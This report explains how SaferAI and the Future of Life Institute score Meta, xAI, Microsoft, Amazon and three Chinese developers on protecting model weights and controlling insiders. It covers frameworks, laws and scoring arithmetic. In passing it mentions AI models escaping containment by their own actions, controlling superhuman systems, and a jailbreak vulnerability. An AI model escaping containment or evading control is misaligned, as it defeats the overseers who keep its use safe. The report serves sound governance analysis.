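# How independent ratings score Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese AI developers on security and insider controls

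## What is being rated, and which raters cover which companies

Several outside organisations publish scores comparing how AI developers manage the risks of their most capable models. Two of the best known are based on different material. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, gives companies letter grades based on the judgement of seven experts. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scores developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes that scoring in full.

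Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually rank highest in independent ratings. Four American companies, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, come next in most discussions, and this report calls them the second-tier developers. The Chinese developers that raters look at most are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (Zhipu AI in older sources). A customer, regulator or investor might want to know how well any of these seven companies guards its models against theft and what stops its own staff from misusing them.

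### What an insider could do, and what would stop it

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the refusals, filters and usage monitoring that the developer built around it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that safeguards on a deployed model work only while the developer keeps control of the weights.

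An employee already has some of the access that an outside thief would have to gain. The obvious abuse is copying a model's weights, but an employee could also tamper with a system in public use, for example by switching off a filter or editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. An insider can also do harm without copying or changing anything. Developers need versions of a model without safeguards to test the worst it can do. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, provides for testing "helpful-only" models, which do not refuse requests. An insider who can query such a version gets help that the public product would withhold, and if nobody logs internal use, nobody can reconstruct what happened.

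The controls that address these risks are also used outside AI. Amazon describes most of them in an appendix to its safety framework. Least-privilege access means that each employee can reach only what the job requires. Amazon's permission groups update automatically with a person's role and on-call status, and engineers need membership of a restricted group and a hardware security token to access any model system or data. Separation of duties divides dangerous powers between teams. At Amazon, the people who run the data centres cannot access the software running there, and engineers have no privileged access to services they neither build nor operate.

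Under a two-person rule, no employee can carry out a sensitive action without a second person's approval. Amazon applies such rules to "more sensitive operations" and to every code check-in. The check-in rule is a form of change review, which requires a colleague to approve a change before it goes in. Logging records who did what, so that unusual behaviour can set off an alarm or support an investigation, but it doesn't block any action by itself. Amazon says it logs everything operators do when they obtain emergency access to production machines, and monitors employees' access to sensitive resources for unusual patterns.

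Each control covers only part of the problem. Least privilege reduces the number of people who could copy the weights, but a company needs a two-person rule or a block on large transfers to guard against those who still have access. Change review catches tampering with a system prompt only if the company reviews prompt changes as it does code changes. Logging is probably the main defence against quiet misuse of an unrestricted model, since the person misusing it may be authorised to query it. Amazon's appendix is fairly detailed, but it is the company's own account of its company-wide practice and doesn't specify whether reading or exporting model weights requires a second person.

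For the overall strength of protection, developers often refer to a scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels by the attacker that a system could probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals who attack opportunistically
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, typically those of states
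- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions

The RAND scale first covers insiders at its third level, SL3, so a company that aims for SL2 is not claiming to be secure against its own staff. Google DeepMind recommends levels for particular capabilities, from SL2 for a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction to SL4 for one that could automate AI research. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) cites the RAND scale as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights, but gives no level that Microsoft has reached or is aiming for.

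### What the companies have published

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish policies on how they would test for and limit severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR, twelve companies had published such a policy, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

Meta has since replaced its original policy, the Frontier AI Framework, which it had presented as fulfilling its Seoul promise. It introduced version 2 on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling it a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". The change is not obviously an improvement for insider access controls. The old text, as METR quotes it, limited access to a high-risk model to "a core research team" and access to a critical-risk model to "a small number of experts". Under version 2, Meta will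 "initiate protocols for heightened access controls" in both cases, but it does not specify how many people, or which teams, would keep access. Meta explains that very tight limits on access to weights are incompatible with active development, which needs a broader team.

In other parts of version 2, by contrast, Meta now says that it maintains baseline controls to protect the weights of the frontier models it releases under the framework against "internal and external threat actors". It promises to include an overview of its weight security in the report that accompanies each release and to send the authorities, "as appropriate", summaries of the risks from its internal use of frontier models.

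xAI has revised its policy more often than the others. In August 2025 xAI (2025) had a Risk Management Framework, whose security passage claimed protection against theft by "a motivated non-state actor". By 30 December xAI (2025) had a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework in its place, with a statement that it complied with California's new AI law. The latest version known, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and is a good deal more explicit about staff. xAI undertakes to keep a documented "Security Goal" that lists the attackers its defences should withstand, insiders among them, and it reports encrypted weights, role-based access and real-time monitoring against unauthorised transfer. It mentions least privilege too, though in a passage mainly about personal data and user content. There is no two-person rule in the document, and xAI commits itself to maintaining the Security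 Goal without promising to publish it.

Microsoft issued its framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later. It promises security that holds against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" for models it rates as high-risk, and it limits access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams. For critical-risk models, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights, but it says the necessary practices still have to mature. Models with lower ratings get "robust baseline security protection", which Microsoft does not specify. Meta's heightened controls also depend on a risk rating, and both companies rate their own models.

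Amazon published its framework around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That version still appears to be current, although Amazon committed to revisiting it at least once a year. It is the only one of the four current frameworks that mentions two-person rules.

The three Chinese developers had published no safety framework by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. According to Stelling and colleagues, Zhipu (Z.ai) was one of six companies, including Mistral, that signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish a framework, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. The Future of Life Institute nonetheless credits Z.ai with some measures against threats from internal deployment, and Alibaba Cloud with a safety strategy divided between its model team and its security team.

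### What the rules now ask for

Until recently all of this was voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act now places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories commit to enough cybersecurity to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. Measure 6.2 and Appendix 4 of the Code give the details, and explicitly cover both the protection of unreleased weights and insider threats. Signatories must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but this does not make the frameworks public, so a company could have told a regulator a good deal about its insider controls that outside raters will never see.

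California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", so a covered company can no longer leave out threats from its own staff altogether. But the clause prescribes no particular control and, as worded, does not cover an employee who changes the instructions of a product already on the market. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

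New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require published frameworks. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), and the Illinois law starts at about the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could in principle test whether a two-person rule exists in practice, which nobody can do from a published framework.

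The rules already seem to have changed the company texts that the raters read. In its change log, Microsoft attributes its 2026 revision to the EU Code and the California and New York laws. xAI published its December version just before the California law came into force.

### Who rates whom

The two scorecards overlap less than one might expect.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Latest known safety framework | Rated by Future of Life Institute | Rated by SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) |
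|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Version 2, April 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | June 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | February 2026 | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | None by 3 June 2026 | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu AI | None by 3 June 2026 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba | No | None by 3 June 2026 | Yes, as Alibaba Cloud | No |

The gaps in coverage follow from how each rater chooses its companies. The Future of Life Institute selects developers whose models are, or recently were, among the most capable. It consulted a public leaderboard on 11 April 2026, considered whether each company was still investing in frontier models, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose nine companies, not including Microsoft or Amazon. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute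 kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment in advanced research.

In SaferAI's simpler method, Stelling and colleagues score only the frameworks that twelve companies had published under the Seoul commitments. They leave out model cards and research papers, partly because those may describe something a company did once rather than a standing commitment, and partly because some companies publish many more of them than others. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not published a framework, so SaferAI gives them no score, rather than a score of zero.

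Neither scorecard ranks the whole group. Only Meta and xAI appear on both, and Meta scores higher on both. Comparing Amazon with Alibaba, or Microsoft with DeepSeek, means comparing a percentage for the wording of a document with a letter grade from a panel that read a much wider range of evidence, and there is no sound way to convert one into the other.

SaferAI's assessment closed before Anthropic's February 2026 revision, so the published scores predate the current frameworks of Meta and xAI, and almost certainly Microsoft's. Of the four second-tier developers, only Amazon is likely to have a score for its current framework. SaferAI also keeps a ratings website, which the Future of Life Institute describes as last updated in July 2026.

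The two raters also differ in how directly they assess security. SaferAI has a category called "containment measures", which covers information security that prevents a model from being stolen or escaping by its own actions. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it, and looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks that their models create. Only the Institute's scorecard covers the three Chinese developers, so neither scorecard measures how well they protect their weights.

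## Scoring published safety frameworks line by line: SaferAI

SaferAI scores each company's safety framework against the same 65 criteria, giving a percentage for each criterion. Stelling and colleagues publish the reasoning behind every score, usually with the relevant sentences from the framework, so readers can trace a company's security score to specific wording. On security measures, Amazon scores 74%, the highest of twelve companies, and xAI scores 0%. None of the 65 criteria specifically covers insiders, so a customer can't judge from these scores alone how well either company controls its own staff.

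### How the ratings developed

SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024. In *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, Chow (2024) reported that SaferAI found risk management inadequate at OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and worst at xAI. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow that the ratings were meant to develop a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk. SaferAI graded companies out of 5 and required a grade above 4 for strong risk management. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its post on the rating system, it wrote that all the companies were still far from that level.

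For that first edition, SaferAI read everything a company had made public, including research papers and the system cards that describe individual models. It now reads only frameworks, which set out standing commitments rather than one-off work. For example, in 2022 research Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, which searches for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. If Anthropic's current framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater can't tell whether the company still follows it. System cards also vary in depth between models, even within one company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

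The restriction makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes evidence about security. Under SaferAI's current rules, Meta could get credit for promising to publish an overview of its weight security with each release, but not for the overview itself, however informative it is.

The second edition, published in July 2025, used only the companies' frameworks as evidence and gave percentages instead of grades. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), no company was close to strong risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%.

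In the later paper, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and xAI 16%. They compared xAI's framework from February 2025 with its August revision. In the revision, xAI dropped a commitment to let outside red teams test its safeguards by attacking them, and changed "would" to "may" in several places. These changes lowered its scores on outside verification, audit, incident handling and information sharing, and probably explain at least part of its two-point fall. Meta also lost a point, although it didn't replace its framework until April 2026, so differences of a point or two between companies mean very little.

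The paper's figures may no longer be SaferAI's latest, since the Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute also uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for one of its own six domains, although its panel assigns the grades, so the two scorecards are not entirely independent on this subject.

### How a framework becomes a percentage

SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It groups them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

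- Risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and how it expects them to lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company accepts, and which measurements would show that a model needs stronger protection.
- Risk treatment: what the company does to reduce the risk, and how it checks that this works.
- Risk governance: who takes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

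SaferAI weights the criteria within each dimension by its own view of what matters most. Each criterion has a checklist. For internal audit, the framework should include, among other things, a body that gives independent assurance and has the power to review both the risks and the controls.

Each score takes one of seven values. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25% if it gives limited information. A decent account with important gaps earns 50%, and substantial detail with minor gaps earns 75%. Excellent treatment earns 90%, and exemplary treatment earns 100%. The values are closer together at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues want to distinguish a company that has written nothing from one that has written almost nothing. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than hedged ones such as "we may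 consider". If a framework omits a control, the company gets 0% for it, even if the control exists and is effective.

One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions, and a second scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies. Together they went through more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words of explanation and suggestions.

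### Overall scores

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the four dimension scores. Amazon's scores of 11, 16, 23 and 21 average 17.75, which rounds to 18%. Microsoft's average of 18.25 also rounds to 18%.

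These percentages are low partly because SaferAI scores companies against what it describes as an aspirational benchmark, well above what AI companies do today. Anthropic leads with 34%, and no company scores above 50% in any dimension. A company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score only 54%. The scores are more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether any of them is safe enough.

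Meta scores higher than xAI mainly because of risk treatment, and higher than Microsoft and Amazon because of the first two dimensions. Meta published concrete scenarios of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and had a structured process for developing them with experts. xAI also does fairly well on those dimensions because it gives a step-by-step account of how AI might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. This work is useful, but it doesn't address who can copy the model weights.

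### The words behind the security scores

SaferAI scores security in two places. Under risk analysis, it looks for a goal that states how well the company must protect a model once it is dangerous enough to cross one of the company's thresholds. Under risk treatment, it looks for containment measures to meet that goal and reasons to believe they will suffice. The table adds Anthropic and OpenAI for comparison.

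| Company | Security goal stated in words | Measures defined | Proof that measures suffice | Containment measures, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50% | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 10% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The combined score weights the definition of the measures at 60% and proof at 40%, so Amazon's scores of 90% and 50% on the two combine to 74%.

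Amazon scored 90% because it describes its security measures in detail. It names the encryption standard for model data (AES-256 GCM) and the certified service that holds the keys. It describes isolated networks for the machines that train and run models, logs of network traffic, and automatic intrusion detection. Amazon also encrypts any local copies that staff make for experiments. SaferAI withheld the last 10 points partly because Amazon doesn't explain how protection would differ for its most dangerous models.

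Much of this text describes Amazon's current company-wide practices rather than commitments about the future. SaferAI's criterion allows for that, since it covers measures "planned or already implemented". But it doesn't quite fit SaferAI's reason for reading only frameworks, which was that they contain lasting commitments. SaferAI also had to assume that the measures apply to all of Amazon's current models.

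Most of the passages that SaferAI quotes in support of the 90% score are about keeping outsiders out. The main exception is the rule on permission groups and hardware tokens. Encrypting local copies helps against careless or dishonest employees as well as thieves, though it helps less against an employee who is allowed to decrypt them. In explaining the score, SaferAI does not mention Amazon's two-person rules or separation of duties, which are the parts of the same appendix most relevant to insiders, so Amazon might have received the same 90% without them.

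Amazon's stated goal is vaguer than its measures. It wants to prevent unauthorised access to weights or safeguards that would let "a malicious actor" remove those safeguards. SaferAI scored this goal 50% and asked Amazon to explain what counts as a malicious actor. The omission is important for insider controls because the phrase could cover a hostile government, a criminal gang or an engineer with valid credentials, and each calls for different defences.

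Microsoft ranks second of the twelve companies on containment measures. SaferAI credited it with specific measures for high-risk models, tied to levels of capability, but found hardly any proof that they would be enough. At least some of Microsoft's containment measures concern staff, since its current framework names insider threats and limits who can access the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI lost points because each gave detailed measures for one level of danger and only general statements, or none, for the level above.

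Meta scored 75% for its security goal, level with Google DeepMind, but only 10% for its security measures. The goal scored well because Meta's old framework specified a different degree of containment for each level of risk. For a model at the critical level, it would have restricted access to "a small number of experts", which is specific enough for a rater to hold the company to. The framework did not explain how Meta would enforce that limit, for example who would approve additional experts or what would prevent one of them from copying the weights. OpenAI scored 40% for its measures but only 10% for its goal, because it declines to state how much security would be enough.

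Meta earned its 75% for wording that restricts which employees can reach a model. This is an insider control, though SaferAI counted it as a goal. Meta has since removed the wording, so it would probably lose some of those points if SaferAI applied the same checklist to version 2. It might gain a few points for the baseline controls it now claims to maintain, but it would need to describe them to gain many.

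xAI's 0% came from a framework in which it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". SaferAI found no detail about what those standards were, and nothing in the phrase concerns employees. The score looks slightly harsh on SaferAI's own scale, where a bare acknowledgement normally earns 10%. Correcting it would make little practical difference, since a reader learns almost nothing from the phrase either way. The score is also out of date, since the security passages in xAI's June 2026 framework are clearly more than no mention at all. Of the four companies' scores, probably only Amazon's 74% can still be read as a judgement on current text.

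SaferAI's glossary lists "insider threat programs" as an example of containment, alongside network isolation, access controls and encryption. SaferAI also withheld points from Anthropic because, a week before releasing a model that required one of its security standards, the company narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to withstand. But a company can earn most of the available points with encryption and network defences, and SaferAI publishes no separate score for insider controls.

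### Why Amazon's lead on security hardly affects its total

Containment measures make up 35% of the mitigation measures score. That score is half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of a company's overall score. Containment measures therefore account for about 4.4% of the overall score (0.35 × 0.5 × 0.25), and the security goal accounts for another 1.7%.

Amazon's 74% on containment measures therefore contributes just over 3 points to its total of 18%. Amazon leads Meta by 64 percentage points on these measures, but this adds only 2.8 points overall. Meta makes up 3 points through risk identification alone and nearly as many through risk analysis.

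If xAI had copied Amazon's security measures word for word and received the same 74% score for them, its total would have risen from 16% to about 19%, ahead of both Amazon and Microsoft, with the rest of its framework unchanged. SaferAI's containment score is therefore more useful than its overall ranking to a customer who cares about stolen weights.

The low weight SaferAI gives security is defensible because its ratings are meant to assess risk management as a whole, including threat modelling and the role of the board.

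### Proof and outside checks

A detailed list of measures may still be inadequate, so SaferAI also asks companies to show in advance that their measures meet the goal. Amazon scores highest of the twelve companies at 50%, Meta and Microsoft score 10% each, and xAI scores 0%.

Amazon got half the points partly because every software and AI project must pass a review by a central security team, and partly because it uses formal methods. Its engineers write a mathematical model of how a critical component should behave, then prove that the code behaves that way. They rerun the proofs whenever the code changes and reject any change that fails. Amazon uses formal methods for encryption, access control, and features that automatically reduce people's privileges.

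The last two of these are relevant to insiders. A proof can show that the software enforces Amazon's access rules exactly as written, but not that the rules are sensible, for instance that they allow only the right twenty people to export a set of weights. Similarly, SaferAI gave partial credit because the methods could produce the evidence it wants, but Amazon hasn't used them to show that its measures meet its stated goal.

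Outside verification is even rarer. Anthropic and OpenAI each score 25% for plans or requirements that involve independent security audits, Microsoft scores 10%, and Amazon, Meta and xAI score 0%. In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon thanks METR for feedback during the document's development, but commenting on a framework does not test its controls.

The scoring method hides this weakness. SaferAI lets strong outside verification replace the scores for definition and proof, reasoning that a good independent audit could give the same assurance. Verification therefore counts only when it scores higher than the other two combined, which it did for none of the twelve companies. Amazon ranked first on containment measures even though it described no independent check of them, and the omission did not lower its score.

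SaferAI also scores whether developers keep checking that their mitigations work after the first assessment. Amazon and xAI score 0% here and Microsoft 4%. Amazon monitors its systems for intruders but doesn't describe a routine for checking whether its defences still work. Meta scores 20% for a plan to observe how well mitigations perform in models already in use, which is of little help on security. None of the four gets credit for having outsiders review such checks, while OpenAI gets 50% for regular external assessments and audits of its security.

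### Audit, reporting and responsibility

Controls on staff depend on checks by people who are not subject to them. For example, an access list that was strict when a security team wrote it may have grown since. Several of SaferAI's governance criteria relate to whether anyone would notice such changes.

| Criterion | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners for each risk | 10% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
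| Clear rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Reporting to senior management and the board | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Channels and protection for staff who speak up | 0% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Risk governance overall | 15% | 25% | 21% | 16% |

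Microsoft has the highest internal audit score of the twelve companies, 50%, for stating that its framework falls under wider corporate procedures, "including independent internal audit". SaferAI couldn't tell whether the auditors would examine the controls or only check that staff had followed procedure. The difference matters considerably for insider risk, because a procedural audit might confirm that somebody approved every request for access to the weights but not test whether anyone could get access without a request.

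xAI got 10% for undertaking to "regularly review our adherence" to its framework. That would be a review by xAI of xAI, with no promise of independence. Meta and Amazon got nothing because their frameworks mention no internal audit at all. It is hard to believe that companies of their size have no internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues suggest that large companies with established corporate governance may simply not have carried it over into their AI frameworks, or may not have written about it there.

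SaferAI gave Amazon 50% for external audit because Amazon hires specialist firms and academics to red-team its models, though SaferAI notes that Amazon does not specify whether they are as independent as auditors. These testers try to get dangerous answers out of a model. The passages SaferAI quotes do not mention them checking whether employees have too much access.

If an evaluation finds that an Amazon model has crossed one of the company's danger thresholds, the evaluation team must report this to the senior vice-president for model development, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the plan for reducing the risk and approve it before deployment. This is much more concrete than anything SaferAI found at the other three companies. However, the procedure responds to dangerous capabilities in the model, so an employee caught downloading weights would not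 trigger it. Amazon may well have another procedure for that. xAI scores 0% on reporting because SaferAI found no structured reporting to management in xAI's framework.

Microsoft also does best on responsibility for risks, with 75% for delegating authority to designated senior executives. Microsoft and xAI both score 75% for protecting employees who raise concerns. Microsoft lets employees use its existing reporting channels, anonymously if they choose, and protects them from retaliation. xAI extends its protection to staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. These channels could help against insiders because colleagues may notice misuse that automatic monitoring misses, though SaferAI scores them as part of a company's culture. Amazon and Meta score 0%, but the scores reflect only what their frameworks contain, so their employees may still have ways to report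 problems.

### What the authors concede

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they take every commitment at face value. They may therefore underrate a company that protects its models well but publishes little about it, and overrate one that doesn't follow through on a well-written framework. They cite xAI as an example of poor follow-through because it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. They argue that only independent audits would let outsiders tell such companies apart.

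The raters still defend low scores for sparse frameworks. They argue that the criteria cover things companies should document publicly, so a poor score means that the framework as written probably describes inadequate risk management. The argument is fairly convincing for governance, since a company loses little by disclosing that it has an internal audit team. It is weaker for security details, which an attacker might use, though Amazon's three pages suggest that a company can publish much more than most have without obvious harm.

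SaferAI also concedes that it scores whether a process is present, not how good it is. Amazon gets credit for its permission groups, for example, but it would get the same credit whether a group held ten people or most of the engineering staff. Judging the quality of such a control would require internal documents and data on how it performs, and SaferAI has neither.

The scores themselves are also open to disagreement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp, and the same must be true higher up the scale. If a stricter reader had given Microsoft 50% for the definition of its measures instead of SaferAI's 75%, its combined containment score would fall from 49% to 34%. Microsoft would then drop from second place to behind Anthropic and OpenAI, level with G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework,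 a conflict of interest that Stelling and colleagues disclose. Amazon would still be comfortably first after the same one-step reduction, from 90% to 75%, with a combined score of 65%.

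## Grading by an expert panel: the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's expert panel bases its grades on the wording of companies' safety frameworks, test results, news reports, court cases and companies' answers to a questionnaire. In Summer 2026 the panel gave Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D- each, and xAI and DeepSeek an F each. Very little of the evidence behind these grades concerns the protection of model weights or control over staff.

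### How the panel grades a company

The institute's staff choose the indicators and collect the evidence, and outside experts assign the grades. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): how thoroughly a company tests its flagship model for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders take part.
- Current Harms (9): safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military use.
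- Safety Frameworks (4): the published policy on catastrophic risks, divided up as SaferAI divides it.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4): legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

Staff gathered public documents and press coverage up to 3 June 2026, and on 20 April they emailed each company a 35-question survey. They arranged the results in grading sheets that define each indicator, give a reason it matters and summarise the findings on each company, often with links. The sheets also quote relevant passages from the EU Code of Practice and the laws of California, New York and Illinois as context for the reviewers, not as a marking scheme.

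Seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June. Among them were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Yi Zeng, the dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. Reviewers give each company one letter per domain, from A+ to F, but only in domains that match their expertise. They can weigh the indicators within a domain however they like, so one reviewer could base a governance grade almost entirely on whistleblowing while another looked mainly at legal structure. A short scale gives the rough meaning of each letter. In Safety Frameworks, a C means a basic framework without clear thresholds or governance detail, and an F means no credible framework.

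The institute then converts the letters into numbers. An A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the total. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, whether it contains four indicators or ten.

Individual reviewers' grades are confidential. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute required at least three reviewers for a domain score, but its Summer 2026 description of the method no longer mentions this requirement. With so few reviewers, one person's opinion can matter. If four reviewers grade a domain and one changes a D to an F, the company's total falls by about 0.04.

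### Why the letters do not average to the total

In Summer 2026, Meta got D+ for Risk Assessment, D- for Current Harms, C- for Safety Frameworks, F for Existential Safety, and D+ for both Governance and Information Sharing. Converted to grade points, these grades average (1.3 + 0.7 + 1.7 + 0 + 1.3 + 1.3) / 6 = 1.05. Meta's published total is 1.32.

Rounding is almost certainly the reason. The 2026 edition gives only letter grades for the domains, but in Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute also published each domain score to two decimal places. Meta's six scores were 1.18, 1.33, 1.62, 0.33, 1.28 and 0.85, which average to its published total of 1.10. The institute rounded each score down to a letter grade. Meta's 1.62 for Safety Frameworks and DeepSeek's 1.67 for Current Harms both became a D+ (1.3), although C- (1.7) was much closer. The institute does not state this rule, but it fits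 all 48 domain scores in that edition.

If the institute rounded the same way in 2026, Meta's letter grades are compatible with any total from 1.05 to just under 1.47, and 1.32 is well inside that range. An F is the least precise grade because it covers every score from zero to 0.69. This rounding rule doesn't quite fit the Summer 2025 edition, in which DeepSeek's letter grades average 0.38 but its total is 0.37, so the institute may have rounded differently then.

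Ranking companies by their letter grades can put them in the wrong order. Going by the 2026 letters alone, Alibaba (0.68) would rank above Z.ai (0.57), but Z.ai's total is 0.01 higher. The total is the better measure, though a gap that small between two panel averages is meaningless.

### Grades over three editions

The first Index came out in late 2024. The table gives the grades from the three editions since then. The Summer 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, and the other two sets come from its later reports.

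| Company | Grade | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Overall | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| | Safety Frameworks | D+ | D+ | C- |
| | Governance | D- | D | D+ |
| xAI | Overall | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| | Safety Frameworks | D+ | D+ | D |
| | Governance | C- | D | F |
| Z.ai | Overall | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| | Safety Frameworks | F | D- | D- |
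| | Governance | D+ | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Overall | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| | Safety Frameworks | F | F | F |
| | Governance | D+ | D | F |
| Alibaba | Overall | Not rated | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| | Safety Frameworks | Not rated | F | D- |
| | Governance | Not rated | D+ | D- |

Meta's rise has fairly clear causes. It published a new framework in April 2026 and, unlike for the previous edition, answered the survey. It rose even though its Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D-. In that domain, the institute had just added an indicator for serious incidents, and reviewers brought up Meta's record on children's safety.

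xAI's grade for Safety Frameworks gives a rough idea of how far scores can move when the evidence doesn't. In November 2025 the panel gave xAI 1.50 in this domain, when its latest framework was the one from August 2025. In June 2026 the grading sheets still described the August 2025 framework, and the panel gave it a D, which means a score between 1.0 and 1.29. The same document therefore lost at least 0.2 points. Reviewers may have expected more from companies by then, with California's law in force, or the mix of people grading the domain may have changed.

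The sheets also mistakenly omit the fact that xAI had replaced the August framework by 30 December 2025, five months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. Reviewers who relied on the sheets graded a policy that was no longer in force.

### DeepSeek's rise and fall

DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year. The company published no safety framework in that time.

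Much of the rise came from Information Sharing, where DeepSeek went from an F to a C-, and from Risk Assessment, where it went from an F to a D. The Future of Life Institute noted new evidence that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI and that the company had contributed to Chinese standards on those risks. But the institute had also changed its method. It added three indicators to Information Sharing, moved lobbying there from Governance, enlarged the panel from six to eight, and gave reviewers their first briefing on Chinese regulation.

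Two of the three new indicators can't have helped DeepSeek, because they cover whether a company signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, and DeepSeek had signed neither. The institute also dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, which may have helped because it had previously urged DeepSeek to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards). The briefing probably mattered too. In Winter 2025 reviewers gave Chinese companies credit for national rules on incident reporting, which dated from 2023 and so already applied at the time of the previous edition.

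The fall is easier to analyse because the institute kept all 35 indicators and added only two, both in Current Harms. DeepSeek's six domain scores totalled 6.10 in Winter 2025 and about 2.8 in Summer 2026, a loss of about 3.3 points. Current Harms can account for at most 0.97 of that, if DeepSeek fell from 1.67 to the lowest possible D-. At least 70% of the loss therefore came from domains whose indicators did not change.

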